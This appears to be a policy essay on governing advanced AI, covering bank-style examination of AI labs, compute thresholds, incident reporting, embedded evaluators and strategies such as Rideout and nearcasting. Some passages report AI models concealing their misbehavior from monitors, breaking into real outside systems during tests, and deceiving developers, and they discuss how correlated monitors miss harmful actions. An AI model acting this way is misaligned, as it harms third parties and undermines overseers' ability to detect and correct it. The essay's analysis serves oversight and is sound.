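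A country can't deploy a million new machines before factories have made them. This is true whichever AI method becomes dominant, and it remains true if governments plan around it. But planners can't infer from it how much new factory capacity is needed, because existing factories can already make many kinds of equipment in large numbers.

Mass-produced weapons require factories, but an attacker doesn't need to prove that its weapons are defensive. If productive capacity grows before rivals can check each other's systems, offensive weapons can therefore arrive in large numbers first. Drexler allows for an early phase of competition in offensive weapons. Governments that want to shorten this phase can start work on inspection equipment and agreements now, because neither requires the new factories.

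## Institutional interfaces that could outlast changes in AI

Institutional interfaces are points of contact through which an institution deals with AI developers without depending on how their systems work inside. Examples include a right to audit AI companies and a duty on them to report accidents. These arrangements can outlast changes in the technology, just as an arms inspection agreement can stay in force for decades while the weapons are replaced. If two countries agree to count each other's missiles once a year, they don't need a new agreement for each new type of missile, as long as the inspectors can still recognize it as one.

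Planners can create an institutional interface, unlike a scaling law. But people can also cancel it, or keep it long after it has stopped being useful.

### Why the inside is free to change

Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast about machines was far off, but his earlier work is more useful for judging what lasts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within themselves but only weakly with each other. One of its examples is a building divided into rooms. Suppose temperature differences within a room halve every minute, while differences between rooms halve every hour. After ten minutes, the differences within each room have almost vanished, but those between rooms are still 89% of what they were. Someone next door who wants to know how much heat will come through the wall therefore needs only the room's average temperature, not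 the position of its radiator.

A government agency can treat an AI company in much the same way. Engineers, chips and training data constantly affect each other inside the company, but the agency can ask what a model can do, what has gone wrong and who approved its release. Those questions still make sense after the engineers change their methods. Simon's approximation fails when the links between parts become strong, so a yearly report is a poor way to oversee an AI agent that works on thousands of other companies' computers.

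Rules about design also become outdated faster than rules about performance. If a design rule requires drum brakes of a certain size, disc brakes make it obsolete. A performance rule can require cars to stop from 100 kilometers per hour within 70 meters, whatever brakes they have. But a performance rule needs a test that nobody can cheat. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed millions of diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run cleaner during them. A rule about who may inspect, and when, doesn't depend on a fixed design or test, though it doesn't guarantee that the inspection achieves anything.

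### What bank examiners kept and what they changed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison. American bank examination is more than 160 years old, so its history is a good guide to which parts of such an arrangement last.

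Congress created national banks in 1863. A revised act in 1864 let government examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. It also barred them from examining a bank they helped to run. Today's law describes the examiners' power in almost the same words. National banks then printed their own banknotes and kept their accounts by hand. They stopped issuing notes in 1935, moved their accounts to computers, and now take deposits through phones.

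The right to examine lasted partly because Congress kept fixing the details. Banks at first reported their condition on four fixed dates a year, so they could tidy up their accounts beforehand. In 1869 Congress let the Comptroller of the Currency, who oversees the examiners, demand figures for a date that had already passed. Examiners earned a fee for each examination, which encouraged them to rush, until Congress put them on salaries in 1913. When banks began hiring outside computer firms to do their bookkeeping, a 1962 law let examiners examine those firms too.

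Banks still fail despite examination. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved findings from examiners at the Federal Reserve, which has similar powers over the banks it supervises. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. The examiners had full access and legal authority, but they worked over months, and once the run began, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

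### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have often used training compute to decide which AI developers must report to the government.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
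| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 under the Act's timetable |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Transparency and incident reports, and a published safety plan if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |

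A change of president ended the American order before advances in technology could make it obsolete. President Biden signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on October 30, 2023. The government was still drafting the detailed reporting rule in October 2024, when METR sent comments on it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Eight months later, California adopted the order's figure of 10²⁶.

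A fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities as training gets more efficient. At the eight-month halving rate described earlier, an ability that needed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order would have needed only 10²⁵ by January 2026, when California's law took effect.

A fixed threshold also catches a growing number of ordinary models. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same run will cost less than $2 million within five years. The threshold would then apply to developers that nobody worries about, while missing a small team with an unusually efficient method.

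None of the three thresholds counts the compute customers use to run a finished model. A model just below a threshold could therefore outperform one above it if a customer paid for enough attempts and could recognize the right answer.

Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a simple first filter, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts but can't test the model until it exists. That is a good reason to use compute to decide which developers to examine, but not to treat it as a measure of danger. The EU Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold, add dangerous models that fall below it, and accept a developer's argument that a model above it is harmless. In California, officials must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

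### Thresholds based on ability

The United States currently tests models for ability. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed in June, the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. More efficient training doesn't weaken this threshold, because the threshold depends on what a model can do. But it covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify.

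Outsiders also can't tell whether the tests are keeping up with the models. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and according to The Next Web, the government hasn't published the rest of the framework either. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that when the White House announced in August that it had finished the framework, officials wouldn't say when companies would start using it.

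Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still thinks the order builds significant institutional machinery, and some evidence suggests that such machinery can survive a change of government. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) describes agreements that give the government early access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These build on Biden-era agreements that officials renegotiated under Trump. Because the Trump administration had initially taken a hands-off approach to AI regulation, this was a fairly demanding test of durability, though it covers only one transition.

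### Incident reports

An incident report depends less on how AI works, because it starts from something that has already happened. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, through several generations of aircraft. Pilots have good reason to report, since NASA isn't their regulator and the government waives many penalties for people who do. An AI company that reports its own incident under SB 53 reports it to a state agency, and its products may look less safe than those of a competitor that detected no incidents.

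California requires a report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it defines incidents narrowly, mostly as events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. A model's break-in to another company's computers probably wouldn't count if it hurt no one.

The company must also notice the incident. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehavior and recommended protecting monitoring software as critical to security. If models learn to do this, fewer reports could mean either safer models or better concealment. Incident counts would then be a bad signpost, because Dewar and colleagues' method requires signposts that nobody can fake.

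### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company don't have to wait for it to report. Outside evaluators, by contrast, often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word.

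On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It believes evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

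Six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

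METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, described earlier, was an early trial of these terms. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had removed any evidence and whether the findings depended on what was removed. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the removed evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

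Redactions mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, METR knew of no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. In the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence to keep it from competitors. Planners also badly need to know how fast research is accelerating, so companies with redaction rights may withhold the most where outside evidence would be most useful.

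The arrangement still produced information that the public wouldn't otherwise have had. For example, METR's staff could read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, that version stated with less confidence than the public one that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace of research. METR's October review of another part of the same report disclosed that examples withheld from the public had lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, so readers learned that the public evidence was too flattering.

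SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank has no such power over its examiners. METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic and has published five reviews of its risk reports since October 2025. Ending the arrangement now would embarrass Anthropic, but that protects METR's role less than a statute would, and the protection could fade if the public lost interest.

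### The White House accord

Six companies promised a broader system of checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
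2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

These layers could apply to almost any kind of AI, and auditors have used similar ones in other industries for decades. But the accord creates no legal duties and mentions possible future laws only in vague terms. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

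The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3. Each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

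Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can also hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit. Because these standards are internal, the auditor may end up checking a company against its own rules.

Earlier voluntary commitments, which fifteen AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, are a reason for caution. When Apple joined them, the White House (2024) described the commitments as cornerstones of responsible innovation. That announcement is now archived under a notice that the material is historical.

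### Fitting advanced AI into familiar organizations

Eric Drexler thinks the idea can go further, and that organizations can fit even superintelligent AI into structures they already use. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he starts from projects too large for any one person to understand, such as sending a spacecraft to the Moon. He would divide the work among AI systems and people in a similar way:

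1. Several competing models propose plans and criticize each other's.
2. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems on problems and trade-offs.
3. Specialized systems carry out limited tasks, each with defined authority and a budget.
4. Monitors look for problems, and the plan changes in response.

If institutional interfaces work, roles can stay the same while the models change. Every year, a ministry could replace the model that drafts its plans without changing who approves them or how much money each system may spend.

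Drexler's argument depends on limited tasks. AI safety researchers have long worried that a system with an open-ended goal would seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Drexler thinks this is often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but he denies that capable AI has to work that way. A system with a job to finish on time and within budget should use as few resources as it can. He also doesn't expect every system to be trustworthy, so rivals, critics and monitors would check each other's work.

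Those checks catch much less if the monitors share blind spots. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. A second reviewer with the same miss rate and independent errors would leave 1% undetected. If the second is certain to miss half of what the first missed, and catches 90% of the other half, 5.5% get through. Drexler therefore wants systems with different training and limited communication. This may be hard to arrange, since only a few companies make the strongest models and they train them in similar ways.

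A capable agent may also exceed the limits of its assignment if breaking a rule is the quickest way to finish. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four security tests because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Drexler may still be right that limited tasks don't make agents seek power, but an agent can do serious damage without seeking it.

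Drexler acknowledges such risks, including models that deceive their developers or exploit loopholes in their instructions, but treats them as problems of engineering and governance. His supporters can add that technical restrictions, as well as instructions, should limit what an agent can do. For example, a company that cuts a test off from the internet doesn't have to rely on the model to stay offline.

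This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on working technical barriers and monitors. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October also found several. These results don't refute Drexler, because review is partly meant to find such vulnerabilities. But a company that adopts his structure will have to keep looking for them, because each stronger model may find some that the last one missed.

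### How long each part lasts

An interface can fail because someone ends it, or because it stays in place and stops working.

| Interface | Who can end it | How it can stay in place and stop working |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | EU lawmakers | Developers get dangerous abilities from less compute |
| California's incident reports | California's legislature, or Congress by overriding state law | Companies don't notice incidents, or the definition leaves them out |
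| US testing before release | The president, or a company that stops taking part | Classified tests fall behind the models |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Redactions remove the evidence that matters |
| White House accord | The president, or any company that withdraws | Auditors apply weak standards |

The form of an interface is its most durable part. Bank examination has outlasted the banknotes it originally covered, California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold after Trump revoked it at the federal level, and testing before release has continued under a new president. A planner can reasonably expect governments to still be asking AI companies for tests, reports and access in ten years.

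The legal basis varies much more. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, and a company can end a voluntary agreement almost as fast. A legislature usually needs months or years to repeal a statute. Of the AI arrangements in the table, embedded evaluators and the accord's four layers are the most independent of technical change but have the weakest legal protection.

Effectiveness lasts the shortest time, because developers adapt to the rules and models become too capable for the tests. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its examiners had strong legal powers, so putting METR's access into law wouldn't by itself make its findings reliable. Legislators could still copy the division of labor that developed around the 1864 act. They could put the right to examine AI companies in a statute, where it is hard to remove, and let an agency change the thresholds and tests without a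 new law each time. The agency would need a permanent budget for specialists and new tests, since a threshold or test chosen in 2027 may be obsolete by 2029.

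## What current long-range AI strategies rely on

Governments and funders can already choose among several published strategies for advanced AI. Each depends on particular features of AI development. Assumption-based planning identifies these features by working backward from a plan to what must be true for it to succeed. Most of the strategies concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though experts disagree about the definition.

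### Riding out the race

In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race to AGI would endanger the United States. The race is driven by a belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the US to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It borrows from the Cold War, when each superpower protected enough of its nuclear missiles that neither could hope to win by striking first.

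| What Rideout needs | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| A rival's lead in AI doesn't become permanent | The US survives the transition but ends up much weaker |
| Hardening and backups can absorb the likely attacks | The money buys little protection |
| The US detects new AI-enabled weapons in time to counter them | Countermeasures arrive after the damage |
| Rivals see the preparations as defensive | The preparations intensify the race |

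Whether a lead lasts depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. The growth equation used earlier for research feedback shows how the efficiency gap would change if one country's software were always a year behind another's. If progress accelerates, the leader's software is 5.8 times as efficient as the follower's after one year and 15 times as efficient after three. If progress fades, the ratio falls from 4.4 after one year to 3.2 after three. A country could probably withstand a one-year delay if progress fades, but perhaps not if it accelerates. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones, but nobody yet knows which kind AGI would produce.

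The political scientist James Fearon thinks a lead in AI would matter less in war than people fear. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, he points out that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. If AI produced a perfect missile defense, the weaker country could try to smuggle bombs in. Fearon also looks for things that even a superintelligence couldn't do, such as predicting the direction of an attack when a general has picked it by tossing a coin in private. If he is right, the US could fall behind in AI and still deter an invasion. But it might lose much of its wealth and influence, which nuclear weapons could do little to prevent.

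An unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), accuses Frelinger and Mueller of a contradiction. By its account, they doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they propose a new intelligence center to spot dangerous uses of AI. The two tasks differ, as the reviewer concedes. Satellites might show a new drone factory without revealing anything about the model that will fly the drones. But a software weapon may not require a factory that satellites could detect.

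Rideout relies less on intelligence agencies than its best-known rival, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under their proposal, states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A state that misjudges a rival's progress might then attack for no reason, so *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Reinforcing a power grid, for example, won't start a war if a government is wrong about its rivals.

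### Uncertainty as a reason to cooperate

Eric Drexler also thinks it reckless to bet on winning. He argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that governments' lasting uncertainty about who would win gives them a reason to cooperate, and that certainty would make them less safe. A nuclear power that became sure it was losing might see a threat to its existence and attack while it still could.

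Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a government, losing is worth 0, and a settlement that both sides keep is worth 60 to each. A government should prefer the settlement unless it puts its chance of winning above 60%. If both governments put it at 50%, both will want to settle. If each is 70% confident of winning, both will race, although they can't both be right. Drexler's strategy therefore depends on governments admitting their uncertainty, but military planners have often been overconfident.

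Even two governments that want a settlement may not reach one. A RAND newsletter from December 2025 compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The invented numbers above have this structure. If one side slows down while the other secretly races, the cheat can expect close to 100 and its partner close to 0. If both race, each can expect about 50. Each side does better by cheating in either case, so a settlement needs some way to catch cheats early, which is why Drexler emphasizes verification so heavily.

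Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who also contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. She considers the period before AGI the most dangerous one, because governments that can't tell what a rival can do or intends assume the worst. She would prefer faster progress that others can observe. Drexler partly agrees, and warns that one side's reasonable precautions may look like aggression to the other.

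The two views are partly about different kinds of uncertainty. Not knowing who would win a race discourages a government from starting one, but not knowing what a rival is building tempts it to strike early. Drexler wants agreements that remove the fear of what a rival is building while leaving it uncertain who would win. That may be hard, because an inspector who counts a rival's chips to verify a treaty also learns something about who is ahead.

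In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler expects governments to go on competing much as before, and he doesn't ask them to stop now. He expects them to turn to defense late, once AI can design and build defensive systems quickly and in huge numbers. To prepare, they would study how to deploy such systems, work out how their national interests might change, and encourage unofficial talks with experts in rival countries. He thinks the change could take years rather than decades, and possibly only months.

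This can work only if neither side gains a decisive lead before the turn, because a clear leader would have little reason to make the turn. Each side must also be able to check that the other's new systems are defensive. Otherwise, a million new machines will look like preparations for an attack. As discussed in connection with Drexler's expected order of technologies, mass production could arrive before the means of checking. Governments must also recognize when to make the turn before a crisis overtakes them.

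If any of these conditions fails, a government that had only drawn up plans would lose very little, but one that had raced harder because it expected to change course later could lose a great deal.

### What later AI can do for planners

Many people who expect superintelligence conclude that only one problem is worth working on beforehand, which is making it safe. If that fails, they reason, no other preparation will matter, and if it succeeds, the AI can solve everything else. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reject this in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, for example, searching for them by hand today helps only until then. But they think people should start on a problem now in any of these cases:

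- It will arrive before there is AI that can solve it. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and any later superintelligence would then work for that group.
- The chance to influence it will close. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate.
- People will agree only while they don't know who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having it all. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.
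- Work now would bring useful AI help sooner. Civil servants may need new rules and training before they can use the best models on sensitive work.

By these criteria they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later, apart from keeping a few experts on the subject.

The urgency comes from a forecast that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The forecast is based on growth in research effort, which is about 4% a year for humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold and the computing power needed to run them falls tenfold. Their cautious scenario assumes that AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, which would still multiply it by about ten million in a decade.

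One estimate is that a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase. Allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. Growth of about 2.5 times a year would be enough to reach that, so the projected growth rates could be badly wrong without affecting the conclusion.

The allowance for experiments is a weaker part of the argument. By Amdahl's law, if AI can't speed up a tenth of the work in a field, that field can never advance more than ten times faster, which is exactly the speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lags. The overall forecast may therefore still hold, but it won't help a health ministry that needs to know how fast medicine will advance.

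If progress is slow, much of the preparation would still be useful, since civil servants will need access to good models anyway, but early work on who owns resources in space would look premature. If progress is faster than expected, treaties that take years to negotiate will come too late. And if people can't trust the later AI, the work they left for it won't get done. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that if each advance is modest, people may not agree that anything serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a clear threshold for the start of rapid progress, such as AI having automated half the labor of machine-learning researchers. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether AI crossed a similar threshold, so people would probably argue about this one too.

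### What officials do in a simulated crisis

RAND has been running exercises to find out what American officials would need if advanced AI caused an emergency. By autumn 2025, its staff had run 52 of them using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. He says the aim is to prepare rather than to predict.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the exercise works. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In the runs it describes, participants play senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They hear about a crisis, discuss options and recommend a course to the president. Then they receive an update, set about a week later in this scenario, and advise the president again. Notetakers record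 the discussion, and researchers compare several runs of each scenario.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) report on two other crises. The Viral Uplift scenario was the largest of the three, with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

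| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What the players' advice depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China announces a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year, and a US company says it already has | How they defined AGI, and how much time they thought they had |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A massive cyberattack turns out to come from AI agents that nobody controls | Whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI |
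| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Whether AI changes biological threats completely or only adds to them, and whether to restrict models or pursue the people misusing them |

Exercises like these are useful for showing which facts would change a decision. In the cyberattack scenario, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed, so a government would benefit from being able to trace an attack quickly. In Two Moonshots, players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits Frelinger and Mueller's worry that the belief is dangerous in itself, although people who already favor aggressive policies may also be more likely to hold it.

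The exercises can't show how likely any of these crises is or whether the players' advice would have worked. Smith and colleagues leave judgments about the best policies to later analysis. The 119 participants in the virus scenario talked in ten groups and influenced each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 119. Their top request was for better biological surveillance and early warning, unsurprisingly, since they had just spent two hours on an imaginary pandemic. Players in the cyberattack scenario asked for backup systems and rapid analysis of AI models. RAND could learn more by giving only some groups a capability they requested, to see whether it changes their advice.

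### Steps that nobody should regret

The requests from such exercises are natural candidates for no-regret steps, meaning actions worth taking in every future considered. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six model strategies for the US and ends with several such steps as the foundation for a full strategy. According to a ChatGPT summary (Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*), each of the six has a different goal: leadership in technology, wide use at home, control of global AI networks, safety, benefits for Americans, and benefits for the world.

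AI strategies can rest on conflicting assumptions, so a government can't simply pursue them all at once. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* observes that people who put innovation first assume that breakthroughs build on each other and are hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. The essay recommends choices that hold up across eight possible worlds.

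No-regret steps are politically attractive because people can support them without agreeing about the future. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, want officials to prepare for severe crises whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports on a meeting about "no regrets" actions at which members of Congress and security experts broadly agreed that the risks were serious despite uncertain timelines. Agreement is easiest when the goals are general, and disagreements return when somebody has to pay for a particular step. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, propose two general goals that hardly anyone would oppose: that people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and that rival powers stay stable enough to allow it.

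### Counting the cost of resilience

Resilience has the strongest claim to be a no-regret strategy, because a hospital that can work without its computer network is also better prepared for storms and ordinary hackers. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience could also help a country overtake rivals that got advanced AI first. Accidents and misuse cause losses that offset some of AI's benefits, and Jackson thinks that over time the winner will be whoever has the most left after those losses.

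The argument is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose country A adopts advanced AI two years before country B, and each earns 100 a year from it before accident costs. If accidents cost A 40 a year and the more resilient B only 20, B's total net earnings catch up with A's eight years after A started. If accidents cost them only 10 and 5, B catches up after 38 years. If B's resilience also costs 15 a year, B catches up after 26 years in the first case and never does in the second.

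Jackson's case therefore depends on frequent, costly accidents and fairly cheap protection. He expects the accidents, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. That is plausible but still an assumption about the future, so large-scale resilience isn't a no-regret strategy. A modest amount probably is, because the first backup generator at a waterworks is worth far more than the fifth.

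Hardening data centers could also alarm rivals, much as missile defenses did during the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those defenses, partly because a country that could shield itself might feel freer to attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works only if states can sabotage each other's AI projects, so a government that relied on it might attack a rival's data centers before the rival finished protecting them. Protecting hospitals carries much less of this risk.

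### Monitoring and verification research

Monitoring costs less than hardening a power grid, and detecting an outbreak earlier is valuable whether the virus came from a laboratory or an animal. Monitoring rivals' AI programs is riskier. It might reassure a government that had feared the worst, but it might also convince that government that it was about to lose. Drexler argues that this belief could start a war, and a false alarm could do the same.

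Research on verification is probably the safest of the three. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years to research, negotiate and carry out. If governments wait to start this research until they want an AI treaty, they may not have the tools to verify it. Brundage thinks they could check the most advanced systems, though not the many smaller ones. Observing data centers from outside probably won't reveal whether a computation is civilian or military, so he suggests combining inspections with hardware that can confirm facts about a model without exposing its secrets.

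Governments could still regret using the results. Brundage's proposals for enforcement include switching off chips remotely when a country breaks the rules. A country that buys such chips has to trust whoever can switch them off, and it may decide to make its own chips instead. A flawed inspection method could also give governments false confidence. These dangers come mostly from deploying the technology, so a government can fund the research now and decide later whether to deploy it.

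If nobody reacts badly to a useless step, the regret can't exceed its cost, including what the money and staff could have done instead. "Low-regret" is therefore a more accurate label for most of these steps, but it also fits almost anything cheap. An agency that adopts forty such steps may have no staff left to carry out an important one.

### The case for committing to one scenario

Holden Karnofsky's nearcasting avoids this problem by concentrating on a single scenario. In 2022 he proposed working out what to do if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arrived soon in a world much like today's. He imagined a company called Magma that expects to build it within a year, using roughly the training methods of the time. Magma has six months to two years to take precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. He could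 then ask concrete questions, such as how Magma should test its models and whom it should warn.

A nearcast depends on present methods leading to transformative AI. If they don't, its technical advice may apply to the wrong kind of system. Since 2022, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning with answers a program can check, so anyone using the original version would have to revise parts of it.

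It also depends on the world staying much the same until the AI arrives. If a war breaks out or new laws pass before then, the company may no longer be making the decisions.

Magma's head start is the most doubtful assumption. After GPT-4's year at the top of Epoch AI's index, no model held first place for much more than three months through mid-2026. Time in first place is only an indirect measure of a company's lead, because a company can replace its own model at the top and may have stronger ones it hasn't released. But if Magma's lead were three months, competitors would catch up before it finished any precaution that took six months.

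Despite these weaknesses, there is a good argument for committing to one scenario. Suppose an agency has 100 specialists and faces three possible futures, each requiring a different program that needs at least 60 people to succeed. If the agency splits its staff equally, each program gets 33 people and all of them fail. If it puts everyone on one program, it succeeds in one of the three futures. Hedging is never better here, however likely each future is. A team planning for a particular company and year will also notice missing staff and unwritten rules that it would overlook if it planned for every possible future.

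Supporters of an early date add that short timelines deserve extra attention even if they are unlikely, because only people working now can prepare for transformative AI that arrives in 2028, while others will have time to prepare if it arrives in 2045.

Defenders of hedging can reply that many useful programs don't need 60 people, and that some steps, such as writing an emergency plan, need only a few. In the 60-person example, if each program produced results in proportion to its staff, the equal split would guarantee a third of the full benefit in every future, while committing to one program would risk getting nothing. A planner therefore needs to know how large a program must be before it does any good.

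Committing to a scenario also encourages planners to ignore projects that take longer than it allows. A nearcast for 2028 would not recommend training doctoral students or building a reactor. If everyone had planned that way since 2022, nobody would have started the projects due to finish in the 2030s.

Strategists who commit to a scenario disagree about which one to plan for. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recommends a national strategy for a marathon, in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, and rejects the picture of a short sprint to AGI. A government that planned for only one scenario could neglect either the emergency that nearcasters expect or the schools and factories it would need for a marathon.

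Separate institutions can resolve much of the conflict between concentrating and hedging by committing to different scenarios. A foundation with thirty staff can work entirely on AI that arrives in 2028, while an energy ministry plans for the 2030s. Each can concentrate its effort, and the country is still hedged. This fails if they all read the same forecasts and choose the same scenario, so someone has to check which scenarios nobody is preparing for.
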